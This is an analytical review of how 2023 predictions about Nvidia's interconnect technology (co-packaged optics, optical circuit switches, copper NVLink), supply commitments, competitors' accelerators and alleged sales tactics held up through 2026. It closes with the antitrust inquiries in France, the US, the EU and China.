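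Patel and Xie thought Nvidia would probably put co-packaged optics (CPO) into the NVLink switch of the X100 generation in 2025, since building CPO into the GPU looked too expensive and too hard to make reliable. Nvidia put it into scale-out switches instead. In March 2025 it promised an InfiniBand model, Quantum-X Photonics, for later that year and an Ethernet model, Spectrum-X Photonics, for 2026. It then delayed the InfiniBand model to early 2026.

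Even that date was too early for volume. Lambda, an Nvidia-backed cloud company that rents out GPUs, was still learning to install an engineering sample in June 2026. Lockwood writes in *Spectrum-X Photonics* that Lambda was using the switch in production that month, but Lambda's own account is better evidence. On 16 November, Lambda announced that these switches connected more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs at its site in Quebec. Lambda and Nvidia call it the first large deployment running production work, according to Rojas (2026) in *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*.

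The Ethernet model kept closer to its schedule. Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production* cited TrendForce as saying that it was shipping to selected partners in July 2026. Broadcom was also shipping a CPO switch in limited numbers. In August, StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production With 4x Fewer Lasers* reported that the Ethernet model was in full production and named five manufacturing partners.

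These are still small quantities. Lambda's planning figures give 216 switches for 10,368 GPUs, the number a two-layer fat tree of 144-port switches requires. Huxiu's *光模块股价退潮，AI光互连的革命才刚刚开始* (2026) used the same number to argue that the Quebec site does not prove the supply chain can mass-produce CPO. Low yields, a shortage of test equipment and difficulty bonding the parts together were still limiting output. Colette Kress said that month that the CPO roadmap was on track.

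CPO's benefits look real but modest so far. In Lambda's tests, it carried as much data as pluggable modules, with 3.8 percent less delay within a rack and 10.1 percent less across a larger group of racks. The optics ran at a median of 36°C instead of 51°C. Huxiu says Lambda measured 15 times better reliability, but Rojas attributes that figure to Nvidia, and it is a maximum.

Lambda also calculates that each switch saves 3.05 kilowatts. Across 216 switches that comes to about 658 kilowatts, which Lambda equates to the power of 470 more GPUs. That number is too high, because it counts only the 1,400 watts for each GPU and leaves out the GPU's share of the power for processors, networking and cooling. Even 470 more GPUs would add less than 5 percent to the cluster.

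### Optical circuit switches

An ordinary switch converts incoming light into electrical signals, reads the address on each packet of data and converts the signals back into light. An optical circuit switch (OCS) only redirects the light, for example with tiny mirrors. It cannot read addresses, so each connection stays in place until an operator or control software changes it. It uses very little power and works at any data rate. Morgan (2026) pointed out in *Salience Labs Wants To Scale Up AI With Silicon Photonics Optical Switch* that the technology is old.

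Google made OCS central to its TPU systems. With the TPU v4, Google used OCS to join blocks of 64 chips into a three-dimensional torus, a grid whose opposite edges connect. It can replace a failed block or change the shape of the grid to suit a job. LongPort's translation has "6D Torus", probably because each chip in a three-dimensional torus has six neighbors.

Patel and Xie had heard that Nvidia wanted something similar because the fat tree was reaching its limits. In Lambda's figures, a fat tree for 10,368 GPUs needs one switch for every 48 GPUs, but a fat tree for 41,472 GPUs needs a third layer and 1,440 switches in total, or one for every 29 GPUs.

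Nvidia reportedly preferred a different layout called Dragonfly. It sorts the switches into groups and links every group directly to every other, so most traffic makes only one long hop. But heavy traffic between two groups can overload the few direct links they share. An OCS could help by moving spare links to the busiest pairs of groups.

Patel and Xie thought Nvidia was very unlikely to have an optical circuit switch (OCS) product near shipping by 2025, and they were right. Nvidia does not seem to have announced one by late 2026 either. The closest it has come is joining a $125 million funding round in September 2026 for iPronics, a Spanish startup that makes these switches, as ServerNews reported in *NVIDIA инвестировала в разработчика оптических коммутаторов iPronics* (2026).

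Meanwhile, Nvidia found a way to connect more GPUs with a two-layer fat tree. It can split a GPU's 800G connection into four lanes of 200G and send each lane through a separate network, or plane. A Spectrum-6 switch then works as 512 ports of 200G instead of 128 ports of 800G, and two layers can connect 512²/2 = 131,072 GPUs. Nvidia says its multiplane layouts reduce the number of switches by a factor of 1.7. That nearly matches the saving from removing the third layer, since a three-layer fat tree needs five switches for every three in a two-layer one.

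### Fast copper and late optics

The headline technologies, CPO and OCS, came late, so Nvidia's links were not years ahead in those two areas. Its systems relied on copper and ordinary optics in the meantime. Nvidia sold Blackwell systems for well over a year before any large cluster used CPO. Pluggable modules are not being phased out either. Cisco (2026) announced in October that it and Nvidia were planning a denser pluggable format.

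But 224G SerDes was a headline technology too, and it arrived on time. It is also the main reason Nvidia could do without optical NVLink for so long. Nvidia doubled NVLink's speed twice on copper, first by doubling the speed of each lane and then by sending signals in both directions on the same wires. Optics would have cost far more. Patel and colleagues had looked at a 576-GPU version of the GB200 system that connected racks with pluggable optical modules, and found that the modules made it too expensive to be worthwhile.

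Copper's short reach limits how many GPUs can share one NVLink network, and Nvidia now plans to use co-packaged optics (CPO) to connect more of them. The Rubin Ultra NVL576 would join eight racks of 72 GPUs, with copper inside each rack and optical links between racks. Patel and colleagues expected this system only in small numbers, for testing. It uses the existing Oberon racks, so it does not depend on the disputed Kyber rack.

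Patel and colleagues expected optical NVLink to reach volume with the NVL1152, a Feynman-generation system of eight Kyber racks due in 2028. Jensen Huang told analysts that this system would be "all CPO", while Nvidia's technical blog mentioned optics only between the racks. Patel and colleagues thought copper would probably remain inside the racks. Either way, optical NVLink would reach volume about three years after the date in the October 2023 summary.

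## Did supply and sales tactics hold off rivals?

Nvidia's purchasing did not stop Google and Amazon from getting enough parts to build accelerators in very large numbers. Nvidia grew so fast in the same years that their gains hardly show in its results. AMD's 2024 sales were modest even though it had planned for more supply than its own forecast required. The claims about Nvidia's sales tactics rest mostly on unnamed sources, and no competition authority had reached a final decision on them by the end of 2025.

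### How buying parts can block a rival

A supplier of HBM or CoWoS has to spend heavily on new production lines long before it knows whether demand will last. Nvidia took on much of that risk by placing orders it could not cancel and paying some suppliers in advance, and in return it got a large part of their output. Patel and Xie wrote that Nvidia had secured most of the HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron and most of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, and had then bought up capacity at Amkor, another packaging company. A rival might therefore be unable to make many chips, even if its design was better.

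Nvidia placed binding orders only with critical suppliers it could not replace. It gave other suppliers very large orders but threatened to design their parts out of its next server. Patel and Xie described Google, which develops its TPUs with Broadcom, as an exception to the squeeze because it had secured its own memory and packaging.

Nvidia's *Q2FY24 CFO Commentary*, for the quarter to 30 July 2023, lists $11.15 billion of purchase commitments and obligations for inventory and capacity, and separately $3.81 billion of prepaid supply agreements. Patel and Xie thought no other chip company came close. They also noted that Nvidia had sometimes ordered too much and written off billions of dollars of inventory, but had still benefited overall.

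### Commitments in 2023 and 2026

Three years later, the commitments were 35 times as large. 日本時事新聞's *エヌビディア8〜10月期、売上高2倍の1158億ドル フアン氏辞任後初の決算* (2026) puts them at $390 billion in October 2026, citing documents Nvidia filed with its results on Form 8-K.

| End of quarter | Supply commitments, $ billion | Revenue in the quarter, $ billion | Commitments ÷ revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | 11.15 | 13.51 | 0.8 |
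| October 2025 | 50.3 | 57.0 | 0.9 |
| July 2026 | 279 | 96.2 | 2.9 |
| October 2026 | 390 | 115.8 | 3.4 |

The definitions are close enough for this comparison. Boardroom Alpha's copy of Nvidia's October 2025 commentary calls the $50.3 billion "total supply-related commitments". GraphicSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* describes the $279 billion as money for supply and capacity and lists $29 billion of cloud agreements separately. Adding the prepayments to the 2023 figure would raise its multiple only to 1.1. The $540 billion that Shilov reported in November 2026 is a different measure because it includes commitments to customers.

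Revenue is an imperfect measure, though, because Nvidia's revenue is several times what its products cost. At a gross margin of 74.8 percent, the products it sold in the latest quarter cost about $29 billion. At that rate, $390 billion would pay for more than thirteen quarters. The same calculation for July 2023, when the margin was about 70 percent, gives fewer than three. Nvidia used to order less than a year ahead and now orders several years ahead. According to Kerravala, Colette Kress said the agreements run through the end of the decade.

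Nvidia's share of the world's memory has not necessarily grown at the same pace. Most of the latest increase is for memory over several years, and memory has become much more expensive, so some of the extra money buys the same parts at higher prices. In FactSet's August transcript, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress described "extreme pricing conditions" that had exceeded Nvidia's expectations.

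The bank Morgan Stanley forecast in July 2025 that Nvidia would take about 60 percent of the world's wafers for CoWoS packaging in 2026, Broadcom 15 percent and AMD 11 percent. If that was about right, Nvidia had the majority that Patel and Xie described, but other large buyers could still get supply.

Some of Nvidia's contracts also pay for capacity that would not otherwise exist. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of the substrates that chips sit on, would expand its capacity dedicated to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Production is due to begin in the second half of 2027. Amkor, whose capacity Nvidia was already buying in 2023, is expanding too. Rivals cannot use the dedicated lines, but they don't lose any capacity they had before, unless the expansion uses up equipment or materials they needed.

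Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* more harshly argues that the purchases effectively deny rivals production capacity at TSMC and elsewhere. It adds that Jensen Huang had apparently begun to doubt whether the strategy was sustainable before he left. The board attributed his November 2026 resignation to personal behavior, so it otherwise has no bearing on the strategy.

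Despite all this buying, Nvidia is still short of supply. In August 2026 Kress said customers' forecasts implied that revenue would double in the next fiscal year, but that Nvidia could supply only about 70 percent growth, a figure it raised to 75 percent in November. She expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028. As Timothy Prickett Morgan pointed out in 2023, any buyer Nvidia cannot serve may buy from someone else.

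### The forecasts for 2024

Patel and Xie wrote that Nvidia was aiming for enough supply to sell more than $70 billion of data-center products in 2024. Nvidia sold $115 billion in its fiscal 2025, which covers nearly the same period because its fiscal year ends in late January.

| Nvidia's fiscal year, to January | Data-center revenue, $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| 2023 | 15.0 |
| 2024 | 47.5 |
| 2025 | 115.2 |
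| 2026 | 193.7 |
| 2027, first nine months | about 272 |

The forecast was strictly correct, because $115 billion is more than $70 billion, but it missed the scale of what followed. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, data-center revenue was $107.6 billion, more than ten times the $10.32 billion that NVIDIA (2023) reported for the quarter before the SemiAnalysis report. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, put data-center revenue at about 93 percent of the company's sales.

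Nvidia's gross margin is at least as good a sign of its lead as its revenue. Three years later the margin was near 75 percent, although people who expected the lead to erode had thought cheaper chips would force Nvidia to lower its prices. Nvidia expects 71 to 72 percent in the quarter to January 2027, but Kress blamed the price of memory. Nvidia is raising its own prices to recover some of the loss, which would be hard if it were under pressure from cheaper chips.

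Patel and Xie predicted that AMD would have capacity for low hundreds of thousands of accelerators at most. AMD reported more than $5 billion of revenue from data-center GPUs in 2024 but did not publish a unit count. If we assume an average price between $15,000 and $20,000, $5 billion comes to 250,000 to 333,000 chips, so the forecast looks right.

The supply explanation looks weaker. In January 2024 AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts that the company had planned for more supply than it needed to meet its forecast at the time of $3.5 billion. AMD beat that forecast, so customers may have used up some of the spare capacity. But if AMD could have made more chips than it sold, Nvidia's hold on HBM and CoWoS was not the main limit on AMD's sales that year. Software and customers' caution about a new supplier are more likely to have held sales back.

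Patel and Xie expected Google to be the only rival with capacity for more than a million units. Google doesn't publish how many TPUs it makes, so outsiders can't check the 2024 figure exactly, but Google's later contracts make the forecast easy to believe.

### AMD after the cancelled MI350X

AMD launched an MI350X in June 2025, with compute dies made on TSMC's 3-nanometer process and redesigned base dies. The version that Patel and Xie had heard was cancelled also combined new 3-nanometer compute dies with base dies, but those base dies came from the MI300. Before the MI350X, AMD released the MI325X, an MI300X with more and faster memory.

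Nvidia's schedule may have persuaded AMD to drop one design, but AMD stayed in the market and adopted a yearly schedule of its own. Patel and Xie had expected each AMD chip to compete with a newer and better Nvidia one, but by mid-2025 AMD had matched Nvidia on memory. Its MI350 series and Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra arrived within weeks of each other, both with 288 GB at 8 TB/s. AMD's systems still joined only eight GPUs, compared with 72 in Nvidia's racks.

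AMD meant its MI400 generation to close that gap with Helios, a rack of 72 GPUs. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD GPUs over several years, starting with one gigawatt of the MI450 in the second half of 2026. AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as OpenAI met the targets, so AMD in effect paid for part of OpenAI's business with its own stock. By August 2026 OpenAI's existing and planned commitments to Nvidia hardware were about twice as large, at roughly 12 gigawatts according to FactSet. Most of the hardware in both figures is planned and has not shipped.

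### The custom chips

Google's TPU has become the strongest rival, as Patel and Xie expected. In 2023 Anthropic was one of several fairly small outside users of TPUs. In October 2025 it agreed to use up to a million of them, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars that was due to bring more than a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. Two months later Broadcom disclosed that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of TPU racks from it.

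Amazon also got past the supply barrier. In October 2025 it had nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips running in a cluster for Anthropic, and expected Anthropic to be using more than a million by the end of the year. Patel and Xie had described Amazon as behind in hardware design but able to subsidize its chips, and that seems to have been enough. Amazon still buys from Nvidia, though. Kress announced in August 2026 that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, would deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028.

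Microsoft made much less progress. It announced Athena under the name Maia 100 in November 2023, but the next chip, the Maia 200, did not follow until January 2026. Microsoft has not published volumes that would put Maia near the TPU or Trainium.

Intel's Gaudi 3 failed. Intel had hoped for $500 million of Gaudi sales in 2024 but admitted that October that it would miss the target. This is a problem for Morgan's argument, which used the previous Gaudi as its example of a chip that sold because of the shortage. Nvidia was still turning buyers away in 2024, and few of them went to Intel. A shortage helps a rival only if customers can use its chip without too much trouble. Google and Amazon could use their own chips because they wrote the software themselves and ran the chips in their own data centers.

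### Nvidia's share of the market

Estimates of Nvidia's market share differ mainly in what they count. TechInsights, a semiconductor research firm, estimated that Nvidia made 98 percent of the data-center GPUs shipped in 2023. TPUs and Trainium chips aren't GPUs, so that figure leaves out the competitors that later grew most.

In 2024, Nvidia's data-center business had revenue of $115 billion, compared with $12 billion for Broadcom's AI business and just over $5 billion for AMD's GPUs. That gave Nvidia roughly 87 percent of the total. In 2025, Broadcom's AI revenue rose about 65 percent to $20 billion, while Nvidia's data-center revenue rose 68 percent, so by this measure custom chips had not taken share from Nvidia despite their rapid growth. The comparison is crude because Nvidia's and Broadcom's totals include network equipment and the fiscal years don't line up.

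Revenue also exaggerates how much of the world's AI hardware Nvidia supplies. Suppose Nvidia has 90 percent of revenue at a 75 percent margin, and custom chips have the other 10 percent at a 50 percent margin. The cost of the hardware is then

Nvidia: 90 × 0.25 = 22.5

custom chips: 10 × 0.50 = 5

and Nvidia's share of the hardware by cost is 22.5 ÷ 27.5, or 82 percent. The margins for custom chips are made up for the example, but the effect is real. A cloud company that avoids Nvidia's markup gets more silicon for each dollar.

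Nvidia's sales could grow even if its share of the market fell. If the market doubled while Nvidia's share dropped from 90 to 75 percent, its sales would still rise by two-thirds. The people who expected erosion would then have predicted the loss of share correctly but misjudged its effect on Nvidia's business. Nvidia denies that its share is falling. Kress said in August 2026 that the company was "growing share" as more companies adopted AI models, but gave no percentage.

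### What Nvidia allegedly did to its customers

Many people in the supply chain told Patel and Xie that Nvidia gave more of its scarce H100s to customers that bought its complete servers, network cards, switches or optics, and fewer to those that bought from several suppliers or planned their own chips. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Crusoe got much closer to the amounts they wanted than Amazon did. Patel and Xie pointed to Nvidia's optical transceiver business, which had been minor but had tripled in one quarter and was on course for more than $1 billion in a year.

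Nvidia's 400G network card, the ConnectX-7, came in InfiniBand and Ethernet versions with the same chip and board. SemiAnalysis claimed that customers waited much less time for the InfiniBand version, which required them to buy Nvidia's more expensive InfiniBand switches as well. It said Nvidia made an exception for customers who bought Spectrum-X, Nvidia's Ethernet system.

Server makers reportedly got more H100s if they also took the L40S, a cheaper GPU for ordinary business servers. Patel and Xie compared this to the PC market, where makers of laptops and graphics cards had to buy Nvidia's mid-range GPUs in volume to get enough of the best ones. Nvidia told server makers that the L40S was better than an A100 because it could do more calculations per second. Patel and Xie disagreed, at least for large language models, because a GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce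 each word, and the L40S has less than half the A100's memory bandwidth and no NVLink. Server makers that adopted MGX, a modular Nvidia design that makes servers easier to build and harder to tell apart, were also said to get better allocations.

Nvidia denies treating customers unfairly. Huang told analysts in February 2024 that the company did its best to allocate chips fairly. Later that year, after reports of a US investigation, Nvidia said it "wins on merit" and that customers could choose whatever suited them.

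Part of this has a reasonable commercial explanation. A seller that faces demand several times its supply, and doesn't raise prices enough to clear the queue, has to choose whom to serve. It will tend to pick customers whose data centers are ready, because customers with idle GPUs don't order more. It also has good reason not to depend on three or four giant buyers that are all trying to replace it. And some customers wanted Nvidia's network cards anyway. Patel and Xie themselves wrote that no other company's cards could reliably give an eight-GPU server its full 3.2 terabits per second, because Intel, AMD and Broadcom were still at 200G per card.

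Simple rationing explains the ConnectX-7 claim least well. A shortage of chips or boards should delay both versions equally, and Patel and Xie attributed the difference to how Nvidia had set up its product range. The L40S claim is also hard to explain this way, since a server maker's demand for one GPU is weak evidence of how well it would use another. But both claims rest on the same anonymous sources, and no public contract or internal document has confirmed them.

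The later sales figures fit the claim about smaller cloud companies but don't prove it. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's revenue from the largest cloud companies rose 71 percent from a year earlier, to $60.1 billion. Revenue from all other data-center customers nearly tripled, to $47.5 billion, according to 日本時事新聞. Favoritism could produce this pattern, but so could ordinary growth from a smaller base, or large companies moving some work to their own chips. Kress also attributed it to the large cloud companies renting extra capacity from the small ones.

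The InfiniBand advantage, if it existed, did not keep customers away from Ethernet for long. In the quarter to July 2026, revenue from Spectrum-X, Nvidia's Ethernet platform, was 2.6 times its level a year earlier. Those customers had either left InfiniBand or never chosen it, but they still bought from Nvidia.

By 2026 Nvidia had also begun to secure demand by helping customers pay. It had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI labs. It promised some smaller cloud companies that it would pay for part of a data center's capacity if nobody else rented it, in return for a share of the revenue. It also arranged for a SoftBank Energy campus in Ohio, which OpenAI will use, to host only Nvidia hardware. GraphicSpeak put Nvidia's credit support for that campus at up to $105 billion. Kress expected labs that rely on this kind of help to account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the next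 fiscal year. The Ohio arrangement excludes rivals more directly than anything Patel and Xie described, but it covers only one site, and Nvidia announced the terms openly. Some of Nvidia's sales now depend on its own money, so they are weaker evidence that customers prefer its chips.

### The competition cases

In late September 2023, shortly before the SemiAnalysis report appeared, France's competition authority searched the offices of a company in the graphics-card sector. Nvidia later confirmed that the authority had collected information from it. In July 2024 Reuters reported that France was preparing charges, but the authority had published none by the end of 2025.

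Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that the US Justice Department had sent Nvidia a subpoena. Officials were reportedly asking whether Nvidia made it hard to switch suppliers and penalized buyers that did not use its chips exclusively. Patel and Xie had made similar allegations. Nvidia said it had checked with the department and had not received a subpoena. The department had not sued Nvidia by the end of 2025.

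In December 2024 the European Commission unconditionally approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software shares GPUs among users. The decision covered the merger, not Nvidia's sales practices. Reuters reported that month that the Commission was asking customers whether Nvidia tied GPU sales to network equipment, but those questions had not led to a formal case by the end of 2025.

China's market regulator went furthest. In 2020 it had allowed Nvidia to buy Mellanox, the maker of InfiniBand equipment, subject to conditions. One condition was that Nvidia did not force Chinese customers to take GPUs and network products together. The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024, and in September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's antimonopoly law and the merger conditions. Nvidia said it complied with the law. The regulator did not say which condition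 Nvidia had broken. The conditions also required Nvidia to keep supplying China, which US export controls had partly prevented, and the announcement came during US-Chinese trade talks. The finding is therefore poor evidence that Nvidia bundled its products.
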